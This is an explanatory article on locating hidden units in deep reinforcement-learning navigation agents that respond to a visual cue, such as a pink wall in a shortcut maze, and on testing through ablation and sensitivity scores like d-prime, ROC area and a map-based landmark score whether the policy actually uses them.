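# Finding cue-sensitive hidden units in deep reinforcement-learning networks and testing whether they matter for behaviour

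## What it means for a unit to respond to a cue, and for the policy to use it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that collect reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network with several layers chooses the agent's actions. Researchers often find individual units in these networks whose activity changes when some feature of the surroundings, such as a coloured wall, is present. Such a unit may or may not affect the agent's actions, and testing whether it does requires a different experiment from the one used to find it.

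### The agent and its network

Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, which holds part of the information about the state of its environment. It takes an action $a_t$, the environment changes, and a reward arrives, which is usually zero. An episode is one run of this loop, from a starting position until the agent reaches its goal or runs out of time. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out the quantity that such an agent learns to maximise, the return:

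$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is at least 0 and less than 1. Later rewards count for less, so a short route to a goal has a higher return than a long one.

The policy, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, h_t)$, maps the agent's current observation $o_t$ and memory $h_t$ to a probability for each action $a_t$. A neural network computes this mapping in layers of units, which some papers call nodes or neurons. A unit typically takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function and outputs one number per time step, called its activation. Hidden layers are those between the input and the output. After training, the weights are fixed and only the activations change between time steps.

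Many agents have two outputs, the actor and the critic. The actor produces one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. The critic produces a single number, the value, which estimates the return from the current situation. The training algorithm uses this estimate to calculate whether an action turned out better or worse than expected. After training, the critic's output does not affect which action the agent takes.

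A network without memory keeps no information about an object once the agent turns away from it. A recurrent layer can keep this information because it receives its own activations from the previous step as input. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, is a common type of recurrent layer (the "unit" in its name refers to the whole mechanism). At each step, it uses learned gates to blend its previous activations with a new candidate set. An element of the layer can therefore stay active in response to a wall many steps after the wall has left the agent's view.

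### Tuning and use

A cue is a feature of the environment that carries information about what to do. A unit is cue-sensitive, or tuned to the cue, if its activation differs reliably between situations that differ only in the state of the cue. A unit can be cue-sensitive without the policy using it, so testing for use means changing the unit's activation and checking whether the action probabilities, or the agent's behaviour over whole episodes, also change.

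Take an invented agent that walks along a corridor of doors. A red lamp shines above every locked door. At each step the agent either goes forward or turns back. Its last hidden layer has four units, each with an activation of 0 or 1. The logit for going forward is always 0, and the logit for turning back is

$$z = 4A + 0B + 4C + 0D - 6,$$

which gives a probability of turning back of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The table gives that probability at a door for the intact network, and then for the network with one unit held at 0.

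| Unit held at 0 | Its activation is normally 1 when | Tuned to the lamp? | Turns back at a locked door | Turns back at an unlocked door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 88% | 12% |
| A | the lamp is on | yes | 12% | 12% |
| B | the lamp is on | yes | 88% | 12% |
| C | the agent is at a door | no | 12% | under 1% |
| D | the floor is tiled | no | 88% | 12% |

These four units cover every combination of tuned and used. Unit A is tuned to the lamp, and the policy uses it. Unit B is just as well tuned, but its outgoing weight is zero, so the policy doesn't use it. Unit C has the same activation at a given spot whether the lamp is on or off, yet without it the agent walks into locked doors. Unit D is neither tuned nor used.

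Recording activations with the lamp on and off will pick out A and B but can't distinguish them, because their activations are identical at every step. Silencing units one by one and observing the agent at locked doors will pick out A and C, because silencing either causes the same fall from 88 to 12 per cent. The lamp steers the agent only through A, which neither experiment can identify on its own.

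Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make the same distinction between information that a network merely represents and information that its later computations use. The cases they collect suggest that units like B are not just oddities. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task does not require, and researchers can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, although only some of those parts predict how people categorise. Hu and colleagues also note that a unit's selectivity was a poor predictor of its importance to the task in image networks, but that other experiments found easily interpretable units whose manipulation did change the output. We therefore cannot safely presume from a unit's tuning that the network uses it, or that it does not.

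The table leaves out redundancy, which can hide a unit's role in a real network. Suppose the corridor agent had two copies of A, and a later unit that switched on if either copy was active. Silencing one copy would change nothing, but silencing both would send the agent into locked doors. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports a similar case in a language model. Removing the output of one unit that distinguished function words from content words changed the model's predictions by less than a thousandth of a nat (a measure of information). Removing the same distinction from the whole layer's output did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction of equal size. The paper attributes the single unit's small effect to "redundancy, not irrelevance". A large effect from silencing one unit is therefore good evidence that the network depends on it, but the absence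 of an effect is much weaker evidence that the network does not.

### Recordings and lesions in animals

Both experiments come from neuroscience. Recording became important to the study of navigation with *The hippocampus as a spatial map* (O'Keefe and Dostrovsky, 1971), which reported the activity of single cells in the hippocampus of freely moving rats. It described the first place cells, each of which fires when the animal's head is within one particular area, whichever way it faces.

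Cells discovered later more closely resemble a unit tuned to a coloured wall. Dickmann, Korte and colleagues (2026), in *The Contribution of Spatially Tuned Brain Cells to Human Navigation Performance*, describe landmark-vector cells, which fire at a specific distance and direction from a particular landmark, and object-vector cells, which do so for any object. In cells like these, as in artificial agents, a response to a place can always be mistaken for a response to the object there. To separate the two, the experimenters in *Place cells are more strongly tied to landmarks* had mice run on a long treadmill belt with each landmark fixed at two or more locations, so that a cell tied to a landmark could fire at each of them.

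The lesion method is older. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* traces it to Broca and Wernicke in the nineteenth century and, in the twentieth, to the patient H.M., who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus. Researchers infer what a region does in the intact brain from the deficit that follows damage to it. The inference is stronger if the lesion impairs one function and leaves another alone, which *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques, calls a dissociation.

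A well-known example comes from *Place navigation impaired in rats with hippocampal lesions* (Morris, Garrud, Rawlins and colleagues, 1982), in which rats in a pool of water could climb out onto a platform. According to *Aniracetam Does Not Alter Cognitive and Affective Behavior in Adult C57BL/6J Mice*, rats without a hippocampus were badly impaired when they had to find the platform by spatial navigation, but had no difficulty when they could see it. Their success with the visible platform rules out the explanation that they could not swim or were not motivated to escape.

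The 1971 paper already combined evidence from brain damage with evidence from recordings. It opens with the observation that rats with hippocampal damage are poor at mazes, and presents its recordings as support for the theory that these rats have lost a map of their environment. Both kinds of evidence were necessary because recordings can show what cells respond to, which damage does not, but they do not show whether the rat needs those cells.

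Brains also have candidates for unit B. Head-direction cells fire when an animal faces one particular way, yet there is reason to think animals can tell direction without the head-direction system, as the title *Why Isn't the Head Direction System Necessary for Direction?* implies. Lesions of the lateral mammillary nuclei, which are part of that system, do affect place cells, making them repeat their firing fields more often across compartments arranged like the spokes of a wheel.

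The second experiment is far easier in an artificial network, because an experimenter can hold a single unit at a chosen value, feed the network the same observations as before, and then undo the change.

### The shortcut maze

From here on, the running example is an agent small enough to record in full, taken from *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Borisyuk, 2024). Its task is a toy version of a test in which people can take shortcuts through a maze or keep to a route they know.

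The arena is a square of 300 by 300 units. A long wall separates a 50-unit-high corridor along the top edge from the rest of the arena, and an invisible goal lies at the corridor's right-hand end. The agent starts somewhere below the corridor, facing a random direction, and can always enter the corridor by a longer route. One section partway along the long wall is pink, and all other walls are white. At the start of each episode, the environment removes the pink section with probability $p$, which opens a shortcut. Each agent trains with a fixed value of $p$.

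Twelve sight lines extend from the agent. Each returns the distance to the wall it meets and two numbers that code the wall's colour, which makes 36 inputs in all. At each step the agent can turn left or right by 0.2 radians, move forward 10 units, or stay put. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 200 steps.

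The pink wall section is present in closed episodes and absent in open ones. Removing it changes distances as well as colour, because sight lines that would have hit the section continue to a wall farther away. A unit that responds differently in open and closed episodes could therefore be tracking either the colour or the distances.

Each layer of the network has 64 units. The last layer that the actor and the critic share before the network splits into two branches is a GRU layer. Liu and Borisyuk looked for representations there because it serves as the agent's memory and feeds both outputs. In their earlier water-maze agent, which had 16 units per layer, they had recorded from the first layer on the actor's own branch. They trained the agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that alternates between collecting a batch of experience with the current policy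 and adjusting the weights based on that experience, while discouraging large changes to the policy in any one update. Training lasted 6 million steps, counted from when an agent's average episode length first fell below 180 steps. At 36 checkpoints they froze a copy of the network and tested it from the same 50 starting positions, once with the shortcut open and once with it closed.

When the shortcut was closed, agents at every value of $p$ quickly reached optimal performance. When it was open, agents trained with $p = 0.1$ took it in about 50 per cent of episodes by the end of training, still a much higher rate than the rate at which they had encountered an open shortcut. Agents trained with $p$ of 0.3 or more all took it in close to 100 per cent of open episodes.

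An agent that nearly always takes an open shortcut, and wastes no time when it is closed, must be picking up the state of the wall from its observations. This behaviour does not show which units carry the information, or whether the agent relies on colour or distance. The 50 per cent figure is harder to interpret, because the average could come from agents that each take the shortcut half the time or from a mixture of agents that always do and agents that never do. Researchers should check each agent's own rate before silencing units, because silencing cannot lower a rate that is already zero.

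Units like B are also likely to be found in the shared layer. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that it is often unclear whether the same information matters to both the actor and the critic. In this maze, if the agent sometimes takes the shortcut, the pink wall helps the critic predict the return whether or not the actor uses it, because a closed wall means a longer route and so a smaller discounted return. Training could therefore make a unit respond to the wall only because this improves the value estimate. An agent with $p = 0.1$ would be a good place to look for such a unit, since it meets the pink wall in nine episodes out of ten and often ignores the gap when there is one.

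Liu and Borisyuk found cue-sensitive units using a landmark score that compares each unit's activity in closed and open episodes. They left ablation, the silencing of those units, to future work, so their single-unit results establish only tuning.

To test whether the policy uses a unit's response to the wall, an investigator would first record the 64 activations with the wall present and absent, score each unit, and check that high scores don't merely reflect the agent having been in different places in the two conditions. The investigator would then silence the high-scoring units and compare the damage with that from silencing others. If several units contribute to the same behaviour or duplicate one another, the effect has to be apportioned among them. Finally, the investigator would give a unit, in an episode without the wall, the value it would have had with the wall present, and see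 whether the agent takes the long way round. In the corridor of doors, this substitution distinguishes A from C. Giving A its lamp-off value at a locked door reduces the chance of turning back from 88 to 12 per cent, while doing the same to C has no effect because C's value never depended on the lamp.

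## Recording activity with and without the cue

To find units tuned to the pink wall, an investigator first chooses a layer of the agent's network, then records its activity in episodes with and without the wall. Liu and Borisyuk recorded the shared GRU layer, which they expected to hold features useful to both the actor and the critic. A unit in an earlier layer depends only on the current observation, so it can respond to the wall only while a sight line is touching the wall. Units on the actor's branch are closer to the action logits, but they can still carry information from the GRU that doesn't affect which action the agent chooses.

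Which units to record depends on the network. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2022), in *Navigation task and action space drive the emergence of egocentric and allocentric spatial representations*, used an agent without memory and recorded the 50 units just before its action outputs. Lan, Hunt and Summerfield (2025), in *Goal-directed navigation in humans and deep reinforcement learning agents*, recorded a layer of LSTM (long short-term memory) units, another common recurrent type. An LSTM unit has both an internal cell state and an output, so researchers should state which of the two they recorded.

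The maze agent's network is small enough that storage doesn't limit recording to one layer. A test of 100 episodes lasts at most 20,000 steps, and 64 activations per step across 36 checkpoints take up less than 200 megabytes. The layer before the GRU is a useful comparison. If a unit there seems to respond to a wall that left the agent's view ten steps ago, either the unit is responding to something else or the log contains a mistake.

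### Fixed starts and frozen weights

Liu and Borisyuk drew their 50 random starting positions and headings once and reused them at all 36 checkpoints, with the shortcut open and with it closed. At every step they saved the agent's position and the GRU activations. They tested frozen copies of the network, so all the activations from a given checkpoint come from one set of weights. They placed the checkpoints more densely early in training, when performance changes fastest.

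Using the same starts in both conditions also helps check the recording. The maze is deterministic once an episode has begun, so the same actions from the same start produce the same observations until the section of wall that differs first comes into view. Up to that step, the open and closed runs should have identical activations, provided that both start with an empty memory and, if the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, use the same random seed. Any difference before that step is due to a bug. The step where the two runs diverge is also a good point for aligning recordings, because it is the first at which the network could have any information about the wall.

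The observation and incoming memory at each step are worth saving along with the activations, because an investigator can then silence a unit later and rerun the network on exactly the same inputs.

### Colour, geometry and route

Liu and Borisyuk point out that the pink wall and the closed passage always occur together in this protocol, so colour and distances change at the same time. An agent that uses the shortcut also takes a different route when the passage is open. A unit's higher activity in closed episodes could therefore reflect the colour, the geometry or the route.

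A unit's activity could plausibly reflect the agent's route rather than the cue. In *Hippocampal representations emerge when training recurrent neural networks*, Jude and Hennig (2020) trained a recurrent network on a maze in which the rewarded action depended on a delayed cue. They found many units selective for the cue and many selective for the choice. If an agent nearly always chooses correctly, the two kinds of unit are hard to tell apart because the cue determines the choice.

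The investigator can separate colour from geometry with a two-by-two design that sets the colour (pink or white) independently of the passage (open or closed). This is easy in the shortcut maze because colour and distance are separate inputs. For every sight line that crosses the section's position, the investigator overwrites the colour inputs with pink or white and leaves the distance unchanged. When the section is white and closed, the agent sees an unbroken white wall. When it is pink and open, the agent sees pink at the distance of the wall beyond the gap and can walk through.

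Write $m_{PC}$ for a unit's mean activation when the section is pink and closed, $m_{WO}$ when it is white and open, and so on. The effects of colour and of the passage are

$$E_{\text{colour}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{PC} - m_{WC}) + (m_{PO} - m_{WO})\right]$$

$$E_{\text{passage}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{PC} - m_{PO}) + (m_{WC} - m_{WO})\right]$$

and the interaction, which measures how far the effect of colour depends on the passage, is

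$$I = (m_{PC} - m_{WC}) - (m_{PO} - m_{WO}).$$

The two effects add up to $m_{PC} - m_{WO}$, the only difference the original protocol measures. The table shows invented means for five units.

| What the unit follows | Pink, closed | White, closed | Pink, open | White, open | Colour effect | Passage effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
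| Passage | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Both, added together | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Only pink and closed in combination | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Both, in opposite directions | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

The original protocol covers only the "pink, closed" and "white, open" columns. The first four units have the same means in those columns, 0.8 and 0.2, so they would look identical. The last unit has a mean of 0.5 in both, so it would look insensitive to the wall, although it responds to colour and geometry.

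Results from a similar design suggest that mixed responses may be common. Lan and colleagues ran agents with frozen weights through four grid environments with different landmark layouts, so the same place had a landmark in some environments but not others. They tested whether each LSTM unit's mean activation depended on which quadrant of the grid the agent was in, whether it was at or next to a landmark, or a combination of the two. Only 6.4 per cent of units responded to landmarks wherever they were. Another 22.9 per cent responded to place alone, and 65.8 per cent to place and landmark together. With a single layout, many of the units in that last group could have been mistaken for pure landmark or pure place units.

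The four means do not identify a unit whose activity depends on the agent's route. Such a unit will have the means in the "Passage" row if the agent chooses its route by distance, and those in the "Colour" row if it chooses by colour. An investigator can detect the unit by comparing episodes within one condition. Some agents trained with $p = 0.1$ may take an open shortcut in some episodes and ignore it in others, so the route differs while the wall stays the same. The two groups of episodes will probably also differ in starting position, so the comparison needs a statistical correction for that difference.

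### Combinations the agent has never met

An agent trained in the original maze has seen only a pink, closed section or a white, open one. The other two conditions (pink but open, white but closed) are new to it, so its units may respond to them in ways that reveal little about their normal tuning.

In *A deep reinforcement learning account of competition and integration*, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng (2026) trained agents to navigate using camera images and a goal vector, which gave the distance and direction of the goal. Agents that always had both signals during training reached the goal in about 56 per cent of tests with vision alone and in 39 per cent with the vector alone. Agents that sometimes lost one signal during training navigated almost perfectly with either. The experimenters also recorded units after removing one signal. In agents that always had both signals during training, the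 place field had shifted in almost all the units that still had one. In agents that sometimes lost a signal, many units' fields stayed where they were as long as the vector remained.

Unfamiliar input can have smaller effects. In a conflict test from the same experiments, the vector pointed away from the goal while the images stayed correct. Agents trained with interruptions had never encountered such a conflict, but they still found the goal more often than with the rotated vector alone.

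In the shortcut maze, an investigator can check whether the layer's activations in the two new conditions stay within the range recorded in the familiar ones, and whether the agent still reaches the goal. If the agent walks into a white, closed section as if it were a gap, that behaviour alone shows that it is relying on colour.

Another option is to include trials without the cue in training, so that its absence is familiar. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained an agent to stop in a reward zone on a linear track, and withheld the signal that marked the zone on half the trials. Withholding the signal did not change where the reward was available. The agent learned to stop correctly in both cases, and the main pattern of activity that tracked its location was similar with and without the cue.

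However, this kind of training produces a different agent. Hawes and Nolan's agent had to estimate its position from its own speed because half the time it had no other information. A maze agent trained with unreliable pink walls might likewise depend less on colour, and recordings from it would then be poor evidence about the original agent.

### What to log at each step

Labelling a whole episode "closed" hides changes within it. At each timestep, the log should record separately whether the cue is in view, whether it was in view earlier in the episode, and whether the fact it signals is true. The table shows these values over one ordinary closed episode.

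| Moment | Pink in view now | Pink seen earlier | Passage closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent starts, facing away from the wall | no | no | yes |
| It turns and faces the pink section | yes | no | yes |
| It heads for the long route, with the section out of view | no | yes | yes |

A unit active only at the second moment responds to the current view, while one that becomes active then and stays active at the third retains a memory of the wall. No unit can reflect the state of the passage at the first moment, because the network has not yet received any evidence about it. Including such steps in an average over the episode dilutes a real response.

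In open episodes, the agent never sees pink, and it learns that the section is missing only when it looks at the place where the section would be. For these episodes, the investigator should therefore also log when a sight line crosses that place, whatever colour it returns, to compare the moment when the agent sees the wall with the moment when it sees the gap.

There is good evidence that recurrent layers retain information after it has left the view. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, a 2026 paper on a simulated drone, reports that linear probes, simple models trained to predict a quantity from a layer's activations, recovered information that was no longer in the drone's current observation. The probes were most accurate at predicting the drone's next action, which is another reason to log the action at every step.

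The design of a task can also separate a visible cue from a remembered one. In one experiment from *A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association* (2021), the simulated agent received a cue for five seconds while it could not move and had no information about its position. The cue then went off and the agent began to navigate, so any response to the cue during the journey had to come from memory.

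The pink wall signals that the agent can't walk through the passage, which is distinct from both the wall's colour and the distances. Even in the two-by-two design, a closed passage always comes with short distances. A pane of simulated glass that stops the agent but lets sight lines through would separate these two as well. The agent could then discover the closure only by bumping into the glass.

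Investigators should set up the log before they run the agents, because they may not be able to reconstruct some variables afterwards. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) describes agents foraging in a large simulated world. The experimenters could not study navigation by landmarks in detail because they could not log the exact positions of all the trees, rocks and lakes.

### Free rollouts and prescribed trajectories

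In a rollout, the agent's actions determine what it sees next. Recordings from rollouts therefore capture the network's normal activity, but they don't separate changes in that activity from changes in behaviour.

Liu and Borisyuk ran into this problem when they compared the GRU layer's joint activity on the way to the shortcut with its activity on the way to the long route. The two patterns grew further apart as training went on. This could have happened because the network was encoding the planned route more clearly or, more simply, because the agent's observations on the two routes had become more different. An untrained agent sometimes takes the long route even when the shortcut is open, whereas a well-trained one takes it only when the pink wall is there.

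They first restricted the comparison to open episodes, and the separation still increased with skill. They then took the recorded actions of one agent that used the shortcut about 60 per cent of the time and replayed them through every agent's network. An agent that always used the shortcut would not have supplied any long-route episodes with the shortcut open. With these prescribed trajectories, all the networks received the same observations in the same order, and the separation still grew with training. However, the differences between agents trained with different values of $p$ shrank or disappeared in both controlled comparisons. The apparently better encoding in agents with more shortcut experience was therefore probably due in part to their behaviour.

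The method suits the two-by-two design. If the investigator replays a path that takes the long route, the agent's position, heading and action at each step are the same in all four conditions, and only the inputs from the wall section differ. A path through the shortcut would not work, because the agent would hit the wall in the closed conditions and end up somewhere else.

However, route can still affect the recordings during replay. When an open gap is visible, the network may favour the shortcut even as the replayed actions carry the agent past it. A unit whose activity depends on the favoured route would then still differ between conditions. Logging the network's action probabilities during the replay helps to identify such units, because the route the network would have taken can be inferred from them.

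Liu and Borisyuk also warn that controlled input can weaken representations, and that an investigator could miss some of them. A network learns its representations together with its policy, but a replay feeds its memory a series of movements that the policy might never have produced. They recommend prescribed trajectories alongside free rollouts. If a unit responds to the wall only in rollouts, its response may come from the agent's movements, or the replay may have suppressed a real response. An investigator can't tell which from the recordings alone.

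### Moving the cue around a stationary agent

In their 2022 experiments, Vijayabaskaran and Cheng kept the agent in one place while they recorded its units. They had first trained it to walk to a red cylinder in a square arena, with the cylinder moving to a new random position every ten trials. After training, they placed the agent at the centre of the arena and moved the cylinder over a grid of 25 by 25 points, recording every unit at each point. They did this for six headings of the agent, 60 degrees apart, which gave 3,750 recordings per unit.

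The resulting map shows where the cue must be, relative to the agent, for the unit to respond. Because the agent stays in place, the activation of a unit tuned only to the agent's location should not change. The agent's field of view covers 240 degrees, so at any heading it cannot see a cylinder in the third of directions behind it. Activations recorded with the cylinder there provide a baseline for the same place and heading.

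They also made maps by moving the agent over a grid of the same size. The tools for these maps are part of their group's simulation software, which Diekmann, Vijayabaskaran and colleagues (2023) describe in *CoBeL-RL*. In a demonstration in that paper, they remade the maps of agent position every 800 training trials, and the number of units with place fields increased. Some units in the cylinder task responded when the cue was at a particular distance and in a particular direction relative to where the agent was facing. Vijayabaskaran and Cheng liken them to egocentric cue direction cells, which other researchers had recorded in mice navigating to cue lights.

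The method is simple in a network without memory, because each activation depends only on the current image, so the recordings can be made in any order. A GRU's activations also depend on its memory from the previous step. An investigator could load a memory saved during a real episode, show the network the altered observation for a single step, and then reload the same memory before testing the next cue position. This measures the immediate response to the cue from that memory, so the test is worth repeating with memories from several points in several episodes.

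In the shortcut maze the cue is part of a wall, so the investigator can't move it freely around the agent, but can shift it along the long wall by keeping the passage closed and changing only which stretch is pink. A unit that responds to the colour itself should be active wherever the patch is in view, while one that responds to pink only at the site of the shortcut should stop responding as the patch moves away.

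## Scoring how strongly a unit follows the cue

A sensitivity score reduces a unit's recorded activations to one number that measures how strongly the unit follows the cue. A maze agent with 64 recorded units and 36 checkpoints has 2,304 scores, too many to check by eye, so the choice of score largely determines which units the investigator then silences.

The investigator must also decide what counts as one observation. Activations at neighbouring steps are similar, so 100 steps from one episode are much weaker evidence than single steps from 100 episodes. A simple solution is to use one number per episode, the unit's average activation over the steps after the wall section first comes into view. Suppose these numbers have a mean of 0.62 over 50 closed episodes and 0.38 over 50 open ones, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in each condition.

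### Difference of means and d-prime

The simplest score is the difference between the unit's mean with the cue present, $m_1$, and its mean with the cue absent, $m_0$:

$$\Delta = m_1 - m_0 = 0.62 - 0.38 = 0.24$$

A unit that becomes less active when the wall is present has a negative difference. Investigators should rank units by absolute value, because a network can convey the same information with low activations as with high ones. Liu and Borisyuk found some evidence of this when they sorted maps of where each unit was active into 12 clusters. The clusters formed pairs in which one map was roughly the other with its sign reversed, and the two clusters in each pair contained about the same number of units.

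The drawback of the raw difference is that it depends on the unit's range. Another unit with means of 0.53 and 0.47 has a difference of only 0.06, but if its standard deviation is 0.05, it separates the two conditions just as well as the first. The next layer can make up for the small range with a larger weight. The score known as d-prime corrects for this by dividing by the typical spread within a condition:

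$$d' = \frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sqrt{(s_1^2 + s_0^2)/2}}$$

Here $s_1$ and $s_0$ are the standard deviations with the cue present and absent. Both units have a d-prime of 1.2. If their activations are normally distributed, guessing "closed" whenever the activation is above the midpoint between the two means would be right in about 73 per cent of episodes.

The spread in the denominator includes everything else that changes the unit's activation. Suppose the first unit also responds to the agent's position, which contributes a standard deviation of 0.16, and that other sources together contribute 0.12. The combined spread is 0.20, since $0.16^2 + 0.12^2 = 0.20^2$. If the investigator compared open and closed episodes at one position only, the spread would fall to 0.12 and d-prime would rise to 2.0. A low d-prime can therefore mean that a unit responds weakly to the cue, or that it also responds to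 much else.

A very high d-prime can also be misleading. If a unit's activation changes by 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.0001, its d-prime is 10, but the change will have almost no effect on the action probabilities unless the outgoing weights are large. The raw difference is therefore worth reporting alongside d-prime.

### Area under the ROC curve

Both scores so far rely on means, which a few extreme episodes can distort. The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve depends only on the order of the activations. The curve plots the percentage of closed episodes with activations above a threshold (hits) against the percentage of open episodes above it (false alarms), for every possible threshold. For the unit with means of 0.62 and 0.38, again assuming normal distributions, a threshold of 0.50 gives 73 per cent hits and 27 per cent false alarms. Raising it to 0.62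 gives 50 per cent hits and about 12 per cent false alarms.

The area under it has a simple meaning. It is the probability that a closed episode, picked at random, has a higher activation than an open episode picked at random, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUC} = P(x_1 > x_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(x_1 = x_0)$$

A value of 0.5 means that the order of the activations is no guide to the cue, while 1 or 0 means that one threshold separates the two conditions perfectly. For normal distributions the area follows from d-prime:

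$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(0.85) \approx 0.80$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 50 episodes in each condition there are 2,500 possible pairs, and the closed episode has the higher activation in about 2,000 of them.

Because the area depends only on the order of the activations, it can't rise once the conditions stop overlapping. A unit that moves from 0.50 to 0.51 without noise scores 1, and so does a unit that moves from 0 to 0.9.

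### Mutual information and graded cues

A unit can carry perfect information about the cue and still show no sensitivity on any of these measures. For example, a unit's activation might rise to 0.8 when the agent sees the pink section from the left, fall to 0.2 when the agent sees it from the right, and stay at 0.5 in open episodes. If half the starting positions lie on each side, the mean is 0.5 in both conditions. The difference of means and d-prime are then both 0 and the area is 0.5, even though the activation is enough to tell with certainty whether the passage is closed.

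Mutual information registers any statistical relation between the activation $A$ and the cue $C$, whatever its shape:

$$I(A;C) = \sum_{a}\sum_{c} p(a,c)\,\log_2\frac{p(a,c)}{p(a)\,p(c)}$$

The sum runs over the states of the cue and over bins of activation. The result, in bits, is how much learning the activation reduces uncertainty about the cue on average. With equal numbers of open and closed episodes, a unit can carry at most 1 bit, and the left-right unit reaches that maximum. The unit with a d-prime of 1.2 carries about 0.22 bits if its activations are normally distributed, or 0.15 bits if the investigator sorts them into two bins, above and below 0.50.

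This generality has costs. Mutual information changes with how often the cue appears, which d-prime and the area do not. With nine closed episodes to every open one, as in training with $p = 0.1$, even a perfect unit could carry only 0.47 bits. Estimates from limited data are also too high on average. For $R$ bins, $S$ cue states and $N$ independent observations, the excess is roughly

$$\frac{(R-1)(S-1)}{2N\ln 2}$$

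bits. With ten bins and 100 episodes, a unit unrelated to the wall would appear to carry about 0.065 bits, nearly a third of the true figure for the example unit. Nor does the number of bits reveal whether the unit becomes more or less active, so the investigator still has to plot the activations.

Cues with many values, such as the distance to the wall section, call for a different simple score. The usual choice is the correlation coefficient between the activation and the cue,

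$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(c_t - \bar c)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (c_t - \bar c)^2}}$$

which runs from −1 to 1. It works well when the activation rises or falls steadily with the cue. If a unit is most active at a middle distance, the correlation can be near zero, and mutual information is again the safer choice.

Liu and Borisyuk had a similar problem with heading in their water-maze agent. They treated a unit's above-average activity at each heading as an arrow pointing in that direction and used the length of the average arrow as the unit's score. They scored below-average activity the same way. One unit seemed to respond periodically as the heading changed, but it scored low because its arrows largely cancelled.

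### The landmark score

Averaging over an episode also hides where in the maze the cue has its effect. Liu and Borisyuk's landmark score retains the agent's position by comparing a map of a unit's activity in closed episodes with a map of its activity in open ones. They say one could compare average activations instead, but they preferred maps because the difference is easy to see. However, the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same unit.

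To make a map, Liu and Borisyuk divide the arena into a grid of 30 by 30 points, which places the points about 10 units apart, the length of one forward move. At each point they average the unit's activations over all the steps of the 50 episodes, with Gaussian weights that give more influence to steps taken nearby. The usual formula for such an average at grid point $i$ is

$$M_i = \frac{\sum_t w_{it}\,z_t}{\sum_t w_{it}}, \qquad w_{it} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{it}^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

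where $z_t$ is the activation at step $t$, $d_{it}$ is the distance from the agent to the grid point, and $\sigma$ sets how far the map is blurred. They then standardise the map, subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that its 900 values have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The landmark score is the absolute difference between the closed map and the open map.

Dividing by the sum of the weights corrects for how much time the agent spent near each location. Liu and Borisyuk's water-maze paper used weights that fell off exponentially with distance, but divided by the total number of steps. With that formula, a unit with a constant activation of 1 would have high values wherever the agent had spent most time. In the shortcut maze, where the agent takes different routes in open and closed episodes, the formula would produce different maps for the two conditions even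 if the unit's activation never changed.

Liu and Borisyuk report that two maps are clearly distinct when the score is above about 20. The paper does not specify how to turn 900 differences into one number, but the figure of 20 narrows the possibilities. The mean absolute difference between two standardised maps cannot exceed 2. A sum of absolute differences equal to 20 would mean an average difference of 0.02 standard deviations per point, which nobody could see. The Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squared differences, does fit. For two separately standardised maps $x$ and $y$ with correlation $r$ over $n = 900$ points,

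$$\sum_i (x_i - y_i)^2 = \sum_i x_i^2 + \sum_i y_i^2 - 2\sum_i x_i y_i = 2n(1-r),$$

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{1800\,(1-r)}.$$

Identical maps score 0, unrelated maps about 42, and exactly opposite maps 60. A score of 20 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.78, a figure calculated from the definitions rather than stated by Liu and Borisyuk. One version of their paper sets the cut-off for a landmark-sensitive unit at 21 instead of 20, which would correspond to a correlation of 0.755.

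Liu and Borisyuk describe standardisation as part of making any map, which implies that they standardise the open and closed maps separately. If so, the score depends only on the pattern of activity across the arena. The table illustrates this with five invented units, in an arena divided into four equal regions with constant activation within each.

| Effect of closing the passage | Open episodes, by region | Closed episodes, by region | Difference of means | Map correlation | Landmark score |
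|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation rises equally everywhere | 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.62 | 0.54, 0.54, 0.54, 0.86 | 0.24 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation doubles everywhere | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Activation rises in one region | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.80, 0.20, 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 28 |
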